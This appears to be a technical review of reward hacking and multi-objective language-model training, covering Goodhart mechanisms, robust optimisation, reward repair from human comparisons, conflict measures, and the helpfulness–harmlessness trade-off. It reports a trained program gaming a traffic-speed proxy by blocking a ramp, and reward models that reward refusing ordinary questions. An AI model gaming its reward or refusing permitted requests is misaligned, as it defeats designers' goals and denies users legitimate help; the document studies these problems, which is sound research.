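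Regressional Goodhart occurs when a proxy equals the goal plus random noise. The options with the highest proxy values tend to have both a good underlying value and lucky noise, so the goal will be lower than the proxy suggests. How much lower depends on the correlation between the proxy and the goal. If both are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.78, an option that is 1.91 standard deviations above average on the proxy is expected to be about 1.49 above average on the goal, so choosing it still brings a gain.

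In the simplified traffic problem, a permanently blocked ramp is also 1.91 standard deviations above average on the proxy but 2.73 below average on the true reward. This is extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation moves the system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. The relationship may have been a curve that looked straight over the observed range, or a different process may take over, as when the wind is too strong for the instrument measuring it. A correlation test could detect this only if the data included enough cases from the extreme region. Even then, a plot would be more informative than a single coefficient, because the ordinary cases would dominate the coefficient.

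Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention changes the relationship between the proxy and the true reward. Suppose two tests correlate because both depend partly on general skill at taking tests. If a teacher trains that skill, the scores on both may rise, but they become less closely related. If the teacher changes the marks on one test, the marks on the other stay the same. Past data can't reveal either change in advance, but a randomised experiment could.

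The remaining mechanism, adversarial Goodhart, depends on other people or systems with their own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a possibly untrue story that a reward for dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed the snakes. Data from before the reward could not have shown this, because nobody yet had a reason to breed cobras.

The traffic result seems to combine the extremal and causal mechanisms. The program pushed the simulation into a state that ordinary drivers hardly ever produce, and it raised average speed in a way that didn't shorten journeys. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the mechanisms often occur together. A designer couldn't have seen either failure in the correlation under ordinary driving, and that matters more than which name fits.

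### Planning for the worst true reward

A designer can also train the program to do as well as possible under the least favourable true reward that fits the evidence, instead of penalising distance. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) takes this approach, and considers every reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy, and a fixed mean and standard deviation, under the reference policy.

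The simplified traffic problem shows why the least favourable case deserves attention. With only three situations, exactly two true rewards fit the correlation of 0.78, the mean and the standard deviation. A blocked ramp is 2.73 standard deviations worse than average under the actual reward but 5.70 better than average under the other, and the values of the jammed and flowing roads are only moderately different. The designer therefore can't tell from the correlation whether blocking the ramp is very bad or very good.

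A program trained for the worst case would block the ramp about 6% of the time and keep the road flowing otherwise, gaining about 0.77 standard deviations under either true reward. Never blocking the ramp would guarantee only 0.47, because a flowing road is worth less under the other reward. But if blocking were good, the program would miss most of the 5.70 it could have gained by blocking the ramp permanently, so this approach suits designers who worry more about a large loss than a missed gain. The paper acknowledges that the constraints don't limit the true reward of anything that never happens under the reference policy, so it could have any value, which is also a weakness of the lower bound.

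### Repairing the proxy with feedback

The only way to learn about behaviour that the old data don't cover is to look at it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, propose a method for doing this that keeps the designer's proxy and corrects it where it fails:

1. Train a program on the current version of the proxy.
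2. Record some of its behaviour, and some behaviour from a reference policy.
3. Show a person pairs of recordings, one from each, and ask which is better.
4. Learn a correction to add to the original proxy, so that it agrees with the answers, and start again.

In the traffic case, the person would see a recording of the blocked ramp next to one of ordinary driving and choose the ordinary driving. Many corrections to the proxy would fit that choice. The method favours lowering the reward for the rejected behaviour over raising it for the preferred one, and leaving the proxy unchanged where it already agreed with the person. This suits proxies that reward some kinds of behaviour too highly. The researchers believe most known examples of reward hacking involve such proxies.

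They tested the method in the traffic, insulin and pandemic simulations and a small grid world, generating the answers from the true reward instead of asking people. In every simulation except traffic, the method significantly outperformed each alternative in at least one round. The alternatives included Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties and learning a reward from scratch. In traffic, the method was more stable than the alternatives, but learning a reward from scratch did equally well after two rounds. The repaired programs outperformed the reference policy in all four simulations, and the method still matched or beat the alternatives when the reference policy was random. That is an advantage over a distance penalty, which keeps a program close to the reference policy even if that policy is bad.

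Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The repaired and true rewards are then unhackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense, but only over the set of those two policies. The proof also assumes that people compare every relevant pair of recordings, make no mistakes in their answers, and judge behaviour by how far it falls short of the best possible.

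A guarantee over two policies is much weaker than one over everything the program might do, so a repaired reward can still fail when a program is trained for longer. When the researchers trained new programs on the repaired rewards for longer than during the repairs, performance stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic simulations but eventually got worse in the insulin simulation. The repair had corrected the behaviour that earlier programs had reached, but further training led to behaviour that nobody had yet compared with anything. A designer who trains a program for longer, or switches to a stronger optimiser, should therefore collect a new round of comparisons before trusting the repaired reward.

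## Helpfulness and its rivals in language-model training

Developers of language models also train on people's comparisons. They show someone two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and adjust the model to give answers more like the chosen one. But the more helpful answer may be longer, less honest or more dangerous. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, ask whether a developer can tell before training if a model can improve on two objectives, such as helpfulness and honesty, at once. If it can, one model may suit everyone; otherwise, the developer has to choose a balance, or train several models and let users choose.

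### Training with a weight between two objectives

Tsoi and Dönmez used multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO). It starts from a reference model that has been trained to imitate the more helpful answers in a dataset but hasn't yet been trained on comparisons. The developer gives helpfulness a weight w, between 0 and 1, and the other objective a weight of 1 − w.

Take two answers to one prompt. Let h be how much more helpful the first is than the second. Let m be how much better it is on the other objective, according to a reward model, which is a model that has learned from examples to score answers. Let d be how far training has shifted the model towards the first answer, as a change in the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. MODPO minimises the average of −log σ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) and

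z = (βd − (1 − w)m)/w.

The constant β limits how far the model moves from the reference. Ideally, training ends with z equal to h, and then

βd = wh + (1 − w)m.

The model therefore shifts towards the answer with the higher weighted total. Suppose h is 2. If m is 3, the right-hand side is 2.2 at w = 0.8 and 2.7 at w = 0.3, so the model learns to favour the first answer at either weight. If m is −3, the right-hand side is 1 at w = 0.8 and −1.5 at w = 0.3, so the weight determines which answer the model learns to favour.

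Each weight needs its own training run, and the experiments in the paper took about 1,250 hours on graphics processors. A way to predict the result with little computation would save a lot of work.

### Two measurements to make before training

The conflict rate is the share of answer pairs, excluding ties, that the two objectives rank in opposite order. It carries the same information as Kendall's coefficient, which equals one minus twice the conflict rate when there are no ties. Any rate above zero means the objectives conflict in the strict sense. In one of the datasets, helpfulness and correctness conflict on less than 3% of pairs, which is still about 570 pairs.

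The other measurement is a score correlation. The reference model answers each of 400 prompts once, and a reward model scores every answer on both objectives. The developer then calculates Pearson's correlation between the two sets of scores.

Unlike the conflict rate, this correlation compares answers to different prompts. If answers to easy questions score higher on every objective, the correlation can be positive even though the objectives conflict on every question.

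Tsoi and Dönmez tried both measurements on seven pairs of objectives, each including helpfulness. Four pairs came from HelpSteer, a dataset of answers scored by people, and three from UltraFeedback, whose answers were scored by GPT-4. They trained models at five or six weights for each pair, then used ArmoRM, a reward model that rates several qualities separately, to score the models' answers to the same 400 prompts. The table has eight rows because they trained models both to be more verbose and to be less verbose.

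| Objective alongside helpfulness | Score correlation | Conflict rate | Weights at which both improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (HelpSteer) | 0.98 | 0.03 | All |
| Coherence (HelpSteer) | 0.91 | 0.07 | All |
| Complexity (HelpSteer) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2 of 5 |
| More verbosity (HelpSteer) | −0.16 | 0.23 | 1 of 6 |
| Less verbosity (HelpSteer) | 0.16 | 0.77 | None |
| Honesty (UltraFeedback) | 0.85 | 0.18 | None |
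| Instruction-following (UltraFeedback) | 0.88 | 0.16 | None |
| Truthfulness (UltraFeedback) | 0.81 | 0.19 | None |

In HelpSteer, the measurements worked well. With 90% of the weight on correctness, the correctness score rose from 0.64 to 0.71 and helpfulness from 0.62 to 0.70. That model scored higher on both objectives than the models at the other four weights, so a user would pick it whatever balance they wanted. Tsoi and Dönmez say that offering users a dial in such a case would give them a false choice.

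Concision did trade off against helpfulness. As the weight on helpfulness rose from 0.1 to 0.8, the helpfulness score rose from 0.57 to 0.70 and the average answer grew from 41 words to 217. The conflict rate of 0.77 predicted this trade-off better than the correlation, which was slightly positive.

Even so, the reference model could become much more concise without becoming less helpful. At a weight of 0.4, answers averaged 84 words instead of the reference model's 202, and helpfulness was 0.63 instead of 0.62. The table doesn't list this as an improvement in both, presumably because the small gain in helpfulness could be due to chance. At least among these models, the trade-off became unavoidable only after training had removed words that weren't helping.

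### Long and repetitive answers

Both measurements seem to have clearly failed on UltraFeedback. The correlations were between 0.81 and 0.88 and the conflict rates were below 0.2, but the second objective got worse at every weight.

For honesty and instruction-following, however, helpfulness also got worse at every weight. The reference model dominated all ten of these models, so they gained nothing in exchange for what they lost. This is a sign that something went wrong in training or evaluation, not evidence of a trade-off. Only truthfulness showed a possible trade-off, and only at two weights, where helpfulness rose slightly.

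The trained models gave very long answers. In the honesty runs, the average length rose from 234 words to as many as 897, and the share of answers that repeated some four-word sequence rose from 48% to about 97%. The models always chose the most likely next word, which can make a model repeat itself.

Tsoi and Dönmez then had the same models and the reference model answer again with repetition control, which makes words a model has already used less likely and stops it from producing the same run of four tokens (words or parts of words) twice. The table gives the difference from the reference model at a weight of 0.4.

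| Second objective | Ordinary: helpfulness | Ordinary: second objective | Repetition control: helpfulness | Repetition control: second objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | −0.04 | −0.13 | +0.11 | +0.01 |
| Instruction-following | −0.01 | −0.08 | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Truthfulness | −0.01 | −0.16 | +0.11 | −0.03 |

Honesty and instruction-following improved along with helpfulness at every weight when repetition was controlled, as predicted from the measurements. Truthfulness still fell at every weight. The HelpSteer scores hardly changed, and concision still traded off against helpfulness.

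So most of the apparent conflict in UltraFeedback depended on how the models produced their answers. It is less clear what the new scores mean. ArmoRM may give repetitive answers lower scores even when their content is good, or the answers may have improved. Tsoi and Dönmez acknowledge that the experiment can't separate these explanations, because repetition control changes both the content and the length of an answer.

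Length may also still be distorting the scores. Under repetition control, the models trained for honesty wrote about 340 words on average, while the reference model wrote 114. If ArmoRM scores longer answers higher, the trained models' scores may be too high. Length could also explain the fall in truthfulness, since longer answers contain more claims that could be wrong. A fairer test would have people compare answers of similar length.

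The paper attributes the difference between the datasets partly to who scored them, because GPT-4's scores correlate more strongly with response length than people's do. That is plausible, but the models' training also differed. The HelpSteer models started from Llama-2-7B and trained for 1,000 steps, while the UltraFeedback models started from Alpaca-7B and trained for 400.

When Tsoi and Dönmez left out HelpSteer training examples longer than 512 tokens, about two-thirds of the data, the correlation and conflict rate for correctness barely changed. But at weights of 0.6 and above, both scores ended slightly below the reference and answers were 550 to 600 words long. A developer could not have predicted this from the correlation or the conflict rate.

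Each weight had only one training run, so small differences may be due to chance. Both starting models date from 2023 and are far smaller than today's leading ones. Eight rows are also too few to set a threshold. At a conflict rate near 0.2, both objectives improved at some weights for complexity but at none for truthfulness. The measurements seem useful for spotting extreme cases like correctness and concision, but not for deciding the ones in between.

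### Agreement between reward models

A developer can also compare two reward models by counting how often they rank a pair of answers the same way. If their scores are unrelated, the models will agree about half the time. Agreement well below half suggests that the objectives tend to oppose each other over those answers.

Two objectives can disagree about which output is better in half of all pairs and still trade off very little. Independent objectives disagree about that often, but one output can still be best on both, just as a designer who can set speed and quality separately can choose high values of each. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, using one reward model for the quality of a summary and another for its faithfulness to the post. The two reward models' scores were almost independent. When the researchers varied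 the weight between them, many of the settings gave results that other settings beat on both objectives, and they concluded that there was little trade-off.

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, looked for conflict inside reward models. They trained 54 small models on comparisons of helpfulness, harmlessness or both. Of the test cases that at least one of the two specialised models got right, the model trained on both also got, on average, 57% right on helpfulness tests and 62% on harmlessness tests.

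These figures probably exaggerate the interference, because a specialised model gets some cases right by luck. If all three models guessed at random between two answers, the mixed model would get only 50% of those cases right, even with no interference.

Their study of the models' neurons is more convincing. Nearly half of the neurons most active for one objective were also among the most active for the other. The researchers copied the activity of these shared neurons into the mixed model. Copying from the helpfulness model moved its judgements one way, and copying from the harmlessness model moved them the other way. The two objectives seem to compete for the same neurons in these models. But the models belonged to the small GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, and a larger model might have enough neurons for both.

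### Gradients and gradual losses

Another common test compares the objectives' gradients. An objective's gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises that objective fastest. Researchers often count two objectives as conflicting if the angle between their gradients is more than 90 degrees.

Suppose a model has only two parameters, with a gradient of (2, 1) for helpfulness and (−1, 1) for harmlessness. The effect of a small step on an objective is found by multiplying each part of the step by the matching part of the gradient and adding the results. A step of (0.2, 0.1), which follows the helpfulness gradient, raises helpfulness by 0.5 and lowers harmlessness by 0.1. The angle between the gradients is about 108 degrees, which counts as a conflict under the test. But a step of (0, 0.1) raises both objectives by 0.1. The gradients would have to point in exactly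 opposite directions for every small step that improves one objective to worsen the other.

Comparing the angles between gradients can also miss a decline in one objective. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, trained three small models to solve maths problems, rewarding them for correct answers, clear steps and brevity. They tried ten ways of combining the rewards. In 19 of the 30 runs, one objective fell well below its peak while another kept improving, which they call cross-objective interference. The objective that fell was always accuracy. Yet most of the gradient angles they measured in three models were 90 degrees or less, and the angles approached 90 as training went on.

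If no two gradients are more than 90 degrees apart, a small enough step along their sum can't lower any of the objectives. Accuracy probably fell anyway because training takes hundreds of larger steps, each based on a limited sample of answers.

One of the models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, solved 2% of the test problems before training. When rewarded only for accuracy, it ended at about 54%, with answers averaging 505 tokens. When rewarded equally for all three objectives, it ended at 36%, with answers of 113 tokens. Comparing the model before and after training on all three would show accuracy and clarity rising together, but not that the model ended about 18 percentage points less accurate than when trained for accuracy alone.

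The losses also depended on the model. Of the 19 runs with interference, 18 used the two Qwen2.5 models and one used Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which generally improved on all three objectives with the same rewards. The objectives may still conflict for Qwen3, but a developer can't infer from the Qwen2.5 results that accuracy has to fall.

Lu and Jiang derive a different test, which looks at how the model's possible answers to the same prompt vary. For a small training step of size η,

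change in objective ≈ η × cov(objective, combined score),

averaged over prompts. Training makes answers with an above-average combined score more common, so an objective rises if those answers also tend to do well on it. Suppose a model gives two answers equally often. One scores 1 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, and the other scores 0.6 and 0.9. Their average scores are 0.55 and 0.75, so training favours the second. The covariance between correctness and the average is −0.02, and correctness falls.

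The test detected one decline and missed another. In an experiment on following instructions, helpfulness had a negative covariance on about 42% of prompts and ended 0.04 below its starting value. In the maths experiment, accuracy almost never had a negative covariance but fell from 0.50 to 0.36. The test can miss a decline like this because the formula predicts only the next small step.

Lu and Jiang also used the covariance to adjust the weights automatically during training. In the most effective version, accuracy ended at 0.44 instead of 0.36, but the brevity score fell from 0.96 to 0.86. This changed the balance between the objectives, and Lu and Jiang say it didn't improve both.

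### When helpfulness is a word count

In the instruction-following experiment, Lu and Jiang scored an answer's helpfulness as its word count divided by 150, capped at 1. An answer counted as concise if it was shorter than the model's average answer so far in training. They chose length because earlier research had found that length accounted for most of the gain in helpfulness scores during this kind of training.

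The two objectives conflict because of how they are defined. Up to 150 words, each extra word makes an answer more "helpful" and can make it too long to count as concise. The experiment therefore can't show whether people find short answers less helpful.

Even the conflict between helpfulness and concision doesn't always force a trade-off. An answer of 160 words gets full marks on both if the answers so far average 250 words, but no answer can if the average falls to 120. Two of the training methods ended with scores above 0.99 for helpfulness and above 0.95 for concision. However, those models satisfied only 54% and 49% of the instructions, compared with 69% when the three objectives had equal weights, a loss that the helpfulness and concision scores don't show.

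### Whether helpfulness and harmlessness conflict

Tsoi and Dönmez think the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness is real. They trained Alpaca-7B at six weightings on comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and scored helpfulness and harmfulness with separate reward models.

| Weight on helpfulness | Helpfulness | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.2 | −2.4 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
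| 0.4 | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| 0.6 | 4.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.8 | 5.8 | 11.8 |
| 1 | 8.5 | 13.2 |

None of these models dominates another, so choosing among them means trading helpfulness against harmlessness. But some of that trade-off may be avoidable. The researchers also trained a model at a weight of 0.7, which scored 3.5 for helpfulness and 10.6 for harmfulness, worse on both than the model at 0.6. They did only one run at each weight, so the worse result may be due to chance.

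The training method matters as well. Lee and colleagues compared five methods using the same base model and the same reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. The area between each method's front and a fixed reference point ranged from 6.6 to 10.6. A model on one of the poorer fronts is less helpful or less harmless than a better method could have made it. Along the best front, models that scored higher on one objective still scored lower on the other, at least according to those reward models.

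Average scores also mix very different kinds of requests. Lee and colleagues asked their model which animals someone could hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed some. With equal weights, it also gave advice about licences, local laws and safety. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer. Most people would probably find the list with advice more helpful than the refusal and no more harmful. A request for bomb-making instructions is different, as these made-up scores illustrate.

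| Request | Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | Bare refusal | 0 | 9 |
| Hunting | List of animals | 8 | 8 |
| Hunting | List with legal and safety advice | 9 | 9 |
| Bomb | Bare refusal | 0 | 9 |
| Bomb | Full instructions | 9 | 0 |
| Bomb | Refusal with reasons and an offer of other help | 2 | 9 |

For both requests, helpfulness and harmlessness rank the first two answers in opposite orders. In the hunting case, this doesn't show that the objectives trade off, because the third answer is at least as good as both of the others on both objectives. The conflict comes from a poor choice of answers, and the model can avoid it without giving up anything. The bomb request does involve a trade-off, because no answer is as helpful to the user as the instructions and as harmless as a refusal. The third answer improves on the bare refusal but can't remove the conflict.

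A conflict rate counts both kinds of disagreement equally. If a dataset mostly pairs bare refusals with careless answers, the rate will be high even if nearly every request has a good, safe answer. To find out how many of the conflicts are informative, a developer has to look for good, safe answers that are missing from the dataset. Lee and colleagues describe a similar method by Li and colleagues, which mixes models trained on separate objectives to produce new answers, keeps those that dominate the originals, and trains on them. Failing to find a better answer wouldn't prove that the conflict is informative.

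Reward models can also create conflicts that don't reflect a real trade-off. Tanwar and Atanasova tested their reward models on prompts that a model should refuse and others that it should answer. The ones trained only on harmlessness had learned to reward refusing. They chose correctly about 99% of the time when the right response was to refuse, but about 6% of the time when it was to answer. A developer who used one of them would find a strong conflict with helpfulness, but much of it would come from refusals that didn't make anyone safer.

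A poor measure of harmlessness can also hide a conflict. In another of Lu and Jiang's experiments, helpfulness rose from 0.39 to 0.72 while harmlessness stayed at 0.999. Helpfulness was again a word count, and harmlessness came from a classifier that detects toxic language, so polite instructions for building a bomb could score well on both.

People disagree about whether helpfulness and harmlessness conflict partly because they have different requests in mind. The two do conflict over dangerous requests, and no training method can change that as long as helpfulness means giving users what they ask for. Over ordinary requests, much of the apparent conflict may come from bad answers and crude measures. Developers should therefore test the two kinds of request separately. For ordinary requests, they should count unnecessary refusals against the model and include answers that are both useful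 and careful in its training data. For dangerous requests, they have to decide how much help to withhold. Giving harmlessness the same weight for all requests is a poor way to do that, because a weight high enough to prevent dangerous answers may also make the model refuse ordinary questions about hunting.
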